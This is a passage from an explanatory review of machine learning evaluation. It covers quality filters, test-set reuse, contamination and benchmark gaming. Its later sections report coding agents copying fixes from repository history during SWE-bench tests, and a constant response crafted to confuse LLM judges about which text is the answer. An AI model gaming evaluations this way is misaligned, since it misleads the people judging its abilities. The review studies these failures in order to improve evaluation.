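| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The newly admitted pages originally scored 2 or lower. The figure for FineWeb-Edu comes from the body of the paper, while the abstract puts it at about 7 percent.)

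Even a few percent of the web can be a large share of what a strict filter keeps. If a filter normally admits 10 percent of all pages and rewriting gets another 6 percent through, the added pages make up more than a third of the training data. Average scores also hide the most important difference between the classifiers. At the stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu was the worst of the three at keeping out rewritten pages, letting in about 1 percent of them, even though its mean score moved least and made it look the most robust.

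Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the labels. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from a language model's scores, so they had three master's students score each of 100 documents by the same instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a language model from the same family as the original. This gap probably overstates the error on typical pages, because the researchers had picked documents whose classifier scores changed most under rewriting. Still, the gap suggests that a classifier that matched the language model more closely would not fix the filter.

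Nobody trained a model on the rewritten pages, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm they would do. Some of the higher scores may be deserved, since a rewrite can remove menus and broken sentences, and models often learn well from rewritten text. In another of Mizrahi and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained only on the machine-rewritten part of Nemotron-CC averaged 60.6 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for one trained only on the original pages. That comparison isn't like for like, because the rewritten part includes several rewrites of the best pages. Settling the question would require applying Prentice's condition to pages, by checking whether rewritten pages that score 3 are as useful for training as pages that scored 3 without being rewritten.

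### Whether larger budgets call for looser filters

A cut-off that suits one model may also be wrong for another. Researchers measure a training budget in arithmetic operations. The number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens read.

Mizrahi and colleagues compared filters that kept 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of Nemotron-CC. For each budget they estimated the accuracy of the best combination of model size and training length. The best share to keep grew with the budget *C* and roughly followed

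$$\text{percent kept} = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

so that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the share by about 1.8. Of the four filters, the strictest was best up to about 10²¹ operations, the 10 percent filter around 10²², and the 30 percent filter beyond 10²³. Their models went up to about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the first switch lies within the data and the second is an extrapolation.

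The trend was weaker on DCLM-RefinedWeb, where the exponent was 0.14 instead of 0.25 and the predicted best share at 10²³ operations was still only 10 percent. It was also weak when the researchers held the model at 6.6 billion parameters and trained it for longer. A small difference in the exponent greatly changes the extrapolation. The formula with an exponent of 0.25 reaches 100 percent, meaning no filter, at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the one with 0.14 reaches it at around 10³⁰. Mizrahi and colleagues doubt that a power law holds that far.

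Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar comparison and saw no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suggest that the two studies disagree because Mizrahi and colleagues extrapolate. That can explain the disagreement over the 30 percent filter, but not over the first switch, which Mizrahi and colleagues observed. A simpler explanation is that Nait Saada and colleagues' largest run ended just before the amount of compute at which the other study found the first switch. That run used about 9 × 10²⁰ operations to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens.

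Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, concluded that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the web and made five filtered versions, keeping between 2 and 50 percent of the text. They trained models of various sizes on each of the six datasets, repeating the text as often as they liked, and measured how well each model predicted three other collections of text, two of them educational. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best when trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample.

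The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the researchers made the comparison fairer by giving that version 100 million. The unfiltered sample still did better. Even adding pages with their words in random order improved a large (330-million-parameter) model after enough training, except when there were eight times as many shuffled tokens as real ones. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "Paris" and "France".

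A short calculation from the paper explains why a filter can have so little to offer. Suppose that a share *P* of the relevant passages in the training data support the right answer to a question and the rest support a wrong one. A filter keeps a share *c* of the right passages and *w* of the wrong ones. Under the paper's simple model, the probability that the trained model answers correctly becomes

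$$\frac{P\,c}{P\,c + (1-P)\,w}$$

If half the passages are right and a filter is four times as likely to keep a right passage as a wrong one, the probability that a kept passage is right rises from 50 to 80 percent. If 94 percent are right already, the same filter raises it only to about 98 percent, and a strict filter may remove every passage on the subject. The web seems closer to the second case on exam topics. A language model that read the pages matching astronomy questions judged that an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. On topics where falsehoods outnumber facts, the same calculation would favour using a good filter.

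To estimate when training on the whole web would give better results than training on its filtered version, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens. Larger samples needed disproportionately more training. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample before unfiltered text gave better results, and about ten passes through the largest. Extending the trend to the 240 trillion tokens of the full crawl, they estimated that this point would come at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. That is enough to train a model of about 170 trillion parameters on four passes through the crawl.

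The estimate extrapolates from results at 10 billion tokens to a scale 24,000 times larger. It also compares the raw crawl only with RefinedWeb, a set of mechanical rules that remove foreign-language, repetitive or malformed pages, so it isn't direct evidence of when a quality classifier stops being useful.

### What would reconcile these findings

The three studies asked different questions about supply.

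| Study | Supply of text | Judged mainly by | As budgets grow, the best filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Unlimited, no repetition | Benchmarks | becomes looser |
| Nait Saada and colleagues | Ample, no repetition | Benchmarks | shows no clear trend |
| Mohri and colleagues | Small, much repetition | Prediction of other text | disappears |

When text is unlimited, loosening the filter can help only by adding variety, since developers could instead train the model on more top-scoring pages. When text is scarce, the alternative to a mediocre new page is repeating a good old one, and the new page becomes the better choice much sooner. Model size matters in both cases because a small model that uses capacity on junk has less left for everything else, whereas a large one can learn both.

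On this reading, the findings conflict little. Strict filters suit small models with plenty of text, and the best filter loosens as models grow or good text runs out. Nait Saada and colleagues could not see either effect clearly because their models were too small and had too much text. The choice of measure could still explain part of the difference, because Nait Saada and colleagues also found that a strict filter can raise benchmark scores while prediction gets worse. Mohri and colleagues report roughly the same trends on benchmarks as on prediction, but at their scale the benchmark results were very noisy. A decisive experiment would use one classifier at several cut-offs, vary the supply of text and the size of the model separately, and report both benchmark and prediction results.

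Developers can already work out whether scarcity applies to them. If a model will read *T* tokens from a crawl of *D* tokens, and repeating text more than *R* times brings little benefit, the filter should keep a share of at least

$$k = \frac{T}{R\,D}$$

Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes. With a crawl of 240 trillion tokens and four passes over the filtered data, a training run of 15 trillion tokens can keep as little as 1.6 percent of the crawl, while a run of 100 trillion must keep at least 10 percent. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of repetitions depends mainly on the kind of text and, to a smaller extent, on model size.

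This minimum ensures only that there is enough text. Developers usually choose among the cut-offs above it by training small models, but the cut-off that works best for a small model will tend to be too strict for the full-sized one. Developers can also track, without training anything, how much fiction, medicine and other specialist text survives each cut-off. In Gao's experiment, those shares began to fall well before the accuracy did.

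## Benchmarks reused for years: what fresh test sets show

Researchers judge data filters, like most other ideas in machine learning, by the benchmark scores of the models trained with them. Thousands of these judgments have relied on the same few well-known benchmarks. To find out how much less reliable this reuse has made the scores, researchers can build a new test set using the original method and run existing models on it.

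### Why reuse should inflate scores

Ideally, researchers keep a test set in a "vault" until the end of a project, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts it. In practice, they usually try many variants and keep the ones that score higher on the test set, and this constant reuse appears to void the statistical guarantees.

Picking the best of many finished models inflates its measured accuracy only slightly. Most ImageNet papers compared models on the same 50,000 photographs, so the measured accuracy of a model that is right 75 percent of the time has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Even if the errors of different models were unrelated, the highest scorer among a thousand equally good models would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy, and the highest among a million about 0.9 points above.

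Using old scores to build the next model can inflate its score far more than picking the best of many submissions. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. The best sheet scores about 51.6 percent. Now suppose the person reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50 percent, then answers each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 sheets. The vote scores about 60 percent on this test and 50 percent on any other.

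Honest analysts can do something similar by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst used the held-out data to check which variables were related to the answer, then tested a classifier built from those variables on the same data, which inflated the classifier's score.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10, rebuilt

The two main studies of whether this happens in practice date from 2019, before large language models came to dominate the field. They are evidence about test sets, not about current systems.

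Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). CIFAR-10 was a good candidate for overuse because it was the second most common dataset at NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018).

For ImageNet, the researchers collected photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in about the same years as the originals. They paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed each object, using almost the same instructions as before. For CIFAR-10, they drew on the same larger image collection as the original, and two of the researchers labelled the pictures. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures and the new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000. They then tested existing models on both sets, from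 methods that predate modern neural networks to the best models of the time.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
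| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model scored lower on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The researchers estimated that the ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. Yet the models' ranking hardly changed, apart from swaps between models with almost equal scores.

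Chance cannot explain the drops, because with 10,000 pictures the margin of error is about one point. Either years of tuning had fitted the models to the old pictures, or the new pictures were harder. Comparing many models helps to separate these explanations. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.69 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. If tuning had inflated the scores, later models would have gained less on the new test than on the old one, because they had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test set.

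A slope above one rules out severe overfitting, but a small amount could hide behind it, because harder pictures also produce such a slope. On an easy test the good models bunch together near 100 percent, and a harder test spreads them out. A model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration allows for this. Each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is

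$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(\text{skill} - \text{difficulty})$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If difficulty follows a bell curve and every new picture is harder by the same amount, then every accuracy, converted back into bell-curve units with the inverse of Φ, should fall by the same amount. Overfitting would make it fall further for later models.

For the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's summary table, the fall is 0.42 to 0.47 units, with no trend from the weakest to the best. For ImageNet, it is about 0.32 for the two weakest models and about 0.35 for the other six. That difference equals roughly one point of accuracy, which is within the margin of error. AlexNet and the best model are 26 points apart on the old test, so nearly all of the progress was real.

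The absolute level was much less stable. The researchers assembled three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, which differed in how readily the workers had recognized the object.

| Average share of workers who picked each picture | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 93% | +2.1 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 73% | −11.8 points |

The main results use the last of these sets because it was closest to the original, where the share was 71 percent. As few as ten workers judged each new picture, so some pictures probably reached the required share by luck and were harder than they seemed. If so, part of the 11-point drop comes from a regressional failure in building the new test. Either way, a score of 83 percent on ImageNet depends on which photographs were chosen for the test.

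### Competitions with a second test set

Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their argument, which is that the ranking and the slope would look the same if reuse had lowered every model's true accuracy by the same amount relative to its score. Testing this requires a second test set drawn from the same pool as the first.

Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, scores entrants on two test sets. Entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on the first set in a public ranking, while the second set, used only once, decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public and final rankings in 120 competitions covering many kinds of data and models, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Scores held up, as did the order of entrants, because organizers normally split one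 pool of data in two, so the second set is no harder than the first. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), whose authors have a stake in competitions, says they were "deeply surprised" by these results.

Reuse can do harm on a smaller scale. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed automated searches for the best settings of a learning algorithm. Optimizing the validation score did no harm on new data in about 60 percent of the searches, but it did in the rest. Scoring each setting on many different splits of the data, instead of a single held-out part, greatly reduced the problem.

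### Why the test sets held up

The random answer sheets did so much damage because their author could choose any answer to any question. Image researchers, by contrast, tested only networks that a standard algorithm had trained on a fixed set of other pictures, and those networks turned out to be similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows in theory and by experiment that this similarity keeps a test set reliable for longer. If two models of 75 percent accuracy made unrelated mistakes, the gap between their ImageNet scores would have a standard error of 0.27 points. If exactly one of them is right on only 5 percent of the pictures, the standard error is 0.10 points, so researchers who keep the higher-scoring model gain less from luck.

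The number of classes also affects how easily reusing a test set leads to overfitting. When there are only two classes, a score slightly above chance gives some information about every answer, but with 1,000 classes, a wrong guess still leaves 999 possibilities. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) derives limits on how much an analyst who knows nothing about the labels can gain.

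Research habits may have helped too. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a leaderboard algorithm, the Ladder, that restricts what entrants can learn from their scores, and they suggested that researchers unintentionally follow a similar procedure. People mostly build on results that clearly beat the record, so small lucky differences have little influence on later work. Recht and colleagues could not tell which of these reasons mattered most.

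### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

In all of these cases researchers learned about the test set only through scores. A language model's training data may contain the test itself, because the data comes from the web, where people post benchmark questions and answers.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by creating a new version of GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 set of school mathematics problems. Annotators wrote new problems without using language models, and the researchers matched them to the originals in number of steps and size of answer. Other annotators then solved every problem, and the researchers dropped those where the answers disagreed. The final set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems and cost about $180,000 in annotator pay.

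The new problems closely resemble the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
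| Math-Shepherd (built on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

Microsoft's Phi models and models from the French company Mistral scored higher on the old problems than on the new ones at almost every size and version. The leading 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed almost no gap. These family patterns deserve more weight than single results, which vary with chance and with the prompt. For a model that solves half the problems, chance alone can move the gap by about 4 points either way. A different prompt cut the gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the gap for Math-Shepherd stayed above 7.

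A small gap doesn't prove that the training data were clean. If a model has memorized a share *q* of the old problems and can solve a share *a* of new ones, the gap is

$$q\,(1 - a)$$

For Phi-2, a gap of 6.3 points would require a *q* of about 13 percent. The same amount of memorization would give GPT-4o a gap of less than one point, because GPT-4o could solve nearly all the problems anyway. This experiment could not detect a gap that small. The researchers favour a similar explanation for Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without a gap, because they doubt that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone.

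Leaked questions also probably don't explain the whole of the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign of having seen it in training, tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had a large gap although it assigned the text a rather low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Developers can also raise a score by collecting training problems similar to those in the benchmark, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it.

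The ranking changed little among the 28 models that scored above 70 percent on GSM8K, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between the old and new scores. The exception is again Math-Shepherd, which falls from 12th to 20th. The strongest models scored about the same on both tests, but the old scores were up to 8 points too high for others.

### Preparing for the kind of question

A model that has practised for a benchmark's format will also do well on a fresh test set of the same kind, so the new questions won't reveal the practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. Without leaking any test questions, developers may add exam-style questions to the training text, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers don't regard this as cheating, but it makes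 comparisons between models misleading.

They tested 56 base models, which had not yet had chatbot training, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of four-option questions about many school and professional subjects. Models from after November 2023 beat older models trained with the same amount of compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared on both benchmarks.

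To check whether leaked answers were the cause, they kept the questions but changed the format. In the *cloze* format, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the tester takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models, multiple choice | Lead of newer models, cloze |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 points | no significant lead |
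| ARC Challenge (school science) | 12 points | no significant lead |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11 points | no significant lead |

Memorized answers should have helped in both formats. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, and MMLU scores partly measured that skill rather than knowledge. In Messick's terms, the scores depended on something outside the construct.

This correction changed some rankings. On the uncorrected scores, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal training, all three families reached about the same accuracy for the same compute. Models trained with more compute still did better.

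The evidence for GSM8K is weaker than for MMLU. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems learns some mathematics as well as the format, so the lost lead could have been a real difference in ability that the extra training erased. In the paper's control experiment, the researchers gave the extra training only to older models. Those models then led the ones without it by 22 points on GSM8K, but that lead could have come from learning either the mathematics or the format.

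### Whether rankings then agree

If uneven preparation distorts rankings, equal preparation should make different benchmarks rank models more alike. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained 61 models on the benchmark's own training questions before testing them on it. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

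Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the extra training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked 76 percent of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88 percent after it, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The original scores had disagreed even within one subject, as with the two mathematics benchmarks, whose agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

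Benchmarks could still agree because they share a fault, such as leaked questions. The researchers therefore also ranked models by how well they predicted text people wrote in 2025 on Wikipedia, on the question site Stack Exchange and in scientific papers. All the models came out before 2025, so none could have trained on this text. Agreement between these rankings and the benchmark rankings was 0.48 with the original scores and 0.74 after the models were given equal training. This is good evidence that the corrected rankings reflect something general about the models.

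The method is less helpful for choosing between close competitors. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and much of the agreement may come from larger models beating much smaller ones. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which the extra training had odd effects, such as leaving more than a fifth of the models no better. The method also requires training the models, which some companies do not let outsiders do easily.

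The choice of training data is another weakness. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four sources supplied its 1,000 training examples. Wang and Heckel's own version needs only one question with a known answer, to teach the format. The model then practises on the benchmark's questions without the answers and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

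Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of a benchmark, treating each model's most frequent answer as correct. The models did almost as well on the other half, which they had not practised on. This kind of practice seems to teach a model to use what it can already do rather than to memorize the test.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that various groups had trained further to improve its reasoning. By the groups' own figures, these versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the practice, the lead nearly vanished, although a version trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Most of the groups' training methods had therefore added little that brief practice could not, though the original gains still had some value, since the base model needed extra training to catch up.

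Whether the uncorrected score is the wrong one depends on how the model will be used. Wang and Heckel also tested base models on a clinical diagnosis benchmark, where the models did poorly at first but were about as accurate as doctors after practice. A hospital that intends to train a model on its own cases should compare candidates by their scores after practice, while one that will use a model as it comes should go by the scores from before practice.

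## Benchmarks whose scores were gamed

A model can score well on a benchmark without having the ability it is meant to measure. The model may have seen the answers in training, its developer may have tested many versions and published only the luckiest result, or the grader may accept work that doesn't do the task. Some of this is accidental. For example, a company that trains a model on public code will expose it to the answers to public coding tests.

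### A coding test with public answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem is a fault that somebody reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a developer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. That fix must pass two sets of automated tests that are hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and passes once the fault is gone, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

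In 2024, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of these problems for OpenAI, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. Scores on the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score then rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

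OpenAI audited 138 problems, 27.6 percent of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests, for example, rejects any solution that lacks a function with a particular name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining flawed problems had other faults.

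OpenAI audited only problems that a good model found hard, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the 500. Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated only 5 to 10 percent in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI's figure deserves more weight because its audit covered more than three times as many problems. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's guide to how it runs the benchmark, now labels the benchmark flawed but still gives the older estimate.

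The flawed tests lower scores, and they were in the benchmark before anyone optimized against it. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent. Once a model scored 80.9 percent, the benchmark could barely distinguish it from better ones.

Leaked solutions are a separate fault that raises scores, and it developed as companies trained new models on public code. OpenAI first noticed the leak when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those problems accounted for 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month rise in the best score. For one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which later release of the software had added it.

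To find out how far the leak extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. It gave GPT-5 the solutions and 15 turns to draw out details. Another model rated how much each reply revealed, and OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models reproduced specific details of some problems or their fixes.

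In the clearest example, Gemini reproduced details of a problem's description and fix word for word when given only the problem's identification number. The example from Opus 4.5 is weaker because it reproduced lines that a fix had deleted, which the model could have learned from the old version of the software.

OpenAI does not report how many problems each model could recite, so the leak's effect on scores is unknown. The leak probably matters most on the flawed problems, because a model will rarely guess a function name that the description omits unless it remembers the fix. Suppose two models are equally good at programming and each solves 95 percent of the 418 sound problems. If one remembers no fixes and fails all the flawed problems, it scores about 79 percent overall. If the other remembers the fixes for half of the flawed problems, it scores about 88 percent.

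OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its audit could not show whether the tests were also too lenient, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Some of those fixes may have worked, since maintainers can refuse working code for its style.

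### The recommended replacement

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public problems in four programming languages. When OpenAI questioned models about it, it found leaks less often, and no model recited a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the advice in July 2026 after another audit.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of a benchmark's problems as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these problems, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found that 200 were broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Engineers reviewed the same problems independently, five to each, and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken overall.

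Some tests again rejected correct work, but others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's problems, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent. The two faults shift scores in opposite directions, so a model's overall score could look about right even if many individual verdicts were wrong.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, which is higher than the audit suggests an honest solver should reach. Leaving out the lenient tests, the engineers found that about 25 percent of the problems had strict tests or poor descriptions that would often make a correct solution fail. If correct solutions to these problems always failed, the maximum score would be about 75 percent, or 77 percent by the agents' count. The best model therefore passed at least some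 of these problems. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the fix or looked it up.

VentureBeat reports that in May 2026 the company Datacurve ran a smaller audit, in which a language model judged solutions to 30 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro problems. The benchmark's graders had rejected 24 percent of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5 percent of the wrong ones. With those error rates, a perfect programmer would score 76 percent, someone who solved nothing would score 8.5 percent, and a real difference of 10 points between two models would appear as less than 7. Datacurve has a rival benchmark, and 30 problems leave a wide margin of error, but its 24 percent figure is close to what OpenAI's engineers found.

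Some models could look up the answers during the test instead of remembering them. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that agents in some set-ups could find the existing fix in the project's history or online. CAIS blocked both routes in its own version and warned that others might remain. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

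Looking up answers raises some scores much more than others. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the stored history. That puts about 20 points in doubt, though the model might have solved some of those problems anyway. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found far less copying in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They used a language model to search records of past evaluations, then checked the successful cases themselves. Of 498 SWE-bench Verified problems, o3 had solved two by reading a newer version of the code. The search found no such cases for the other four models, though it may have missed some.

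### Publishing the best of 27 versions

On Chatbot Arena, a website now run by LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, on a scale like the one used in chess. Users write new prompts every day, so a model cannot simply memorize the test. But each rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so a developer can test many versions and publish the one whose rating was raised most by chance.

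For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues collected about 5,800 comparisons from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and traced unreleased models to their developers. They found 27 from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they tested privately. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

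Suppose all 27 versions were equally good, with independent bell-curve errors in their ratings. The average of the largest error, in standard errors, is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the share of it below *x*. The reasoning is the same as for the highest-scoring answer in best-of-*n*. With *n* = 27, the result is 2.0, so the published rating would on average be two standard errors too high.

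To estimate the standard error, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 equal versions would therefore gain about 20 points by luck. A model with a real lead of 20 points wins only about 53 percent of comparisons, but a gap of about that size can matter a good deal in the rankings, since four other models stood between the two identical copies.

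LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the copies' ratings differed by no more than normal statistical noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the highest rating.

LMArena has a better objection to the claimed size of the effect. The paper's simulations suggested gains of about 50 points in one place and 100 in another, and those figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. When a model wins about half its comparisons, one percentage point in its win rate is worth about 7 rating points, so a rating based on *v* votes has a standard error of about

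$$\frac{350}{\sqrt{v}}$$

With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is 6.4 points. The highest score among 50 equally good versions is too high by 2.25 standard errors on average, or about 14 points. With 1,200 votes, the standard error would be 10 points, as in the experiment with identical copies. LMArena's estimate and the 20-point figure are compatible because they are based on different numbers of versions and votes.

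LMArena adds that the bias disappears as new users vote. But if the old votes still count, the remaining bias is proportional to their share of the total. A rating based on 3,000 votes from before the selection and 2,000 from after it would keep 60 percent of the bias. If more than ten models were in private testing at once, LMArena plans to mark a model's rating as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. Calculating the rating from new votes alone would remove this bias.

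The operators also argue that testing several versions helps developers find better models. This is true when the versions differ in quality. If true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will score about 28 points above the average version, and 14 of those points will be real. But the real gain reflects what Arena users like, which may not carry over to other uses. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with 0 to 70 percent Arena data. The win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that a language model, not the site's users, judges that benchmark.

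The two sides also disagree about how open the policy was. LMArena says that in March 2024 it published its rules for testing unreleased models, and that it applies them to every developer. Singh and colleagues say that only some developers knew they could test many versions, and report finding no private models from academic laboratories.

### Graders that accept the wrong work

Some benchmarks use a language model instead of human voters to judge answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these with a program that gave the same irrelevant text in reply to every prompt. Text that merely urged the judge to choose it won less than 1 percent of the time. Text that confused the judge about which parts of its input were answers scored higher than the best verified models of the time.

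| Benchmark | Best verified model | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 57.5% | 86.5% |
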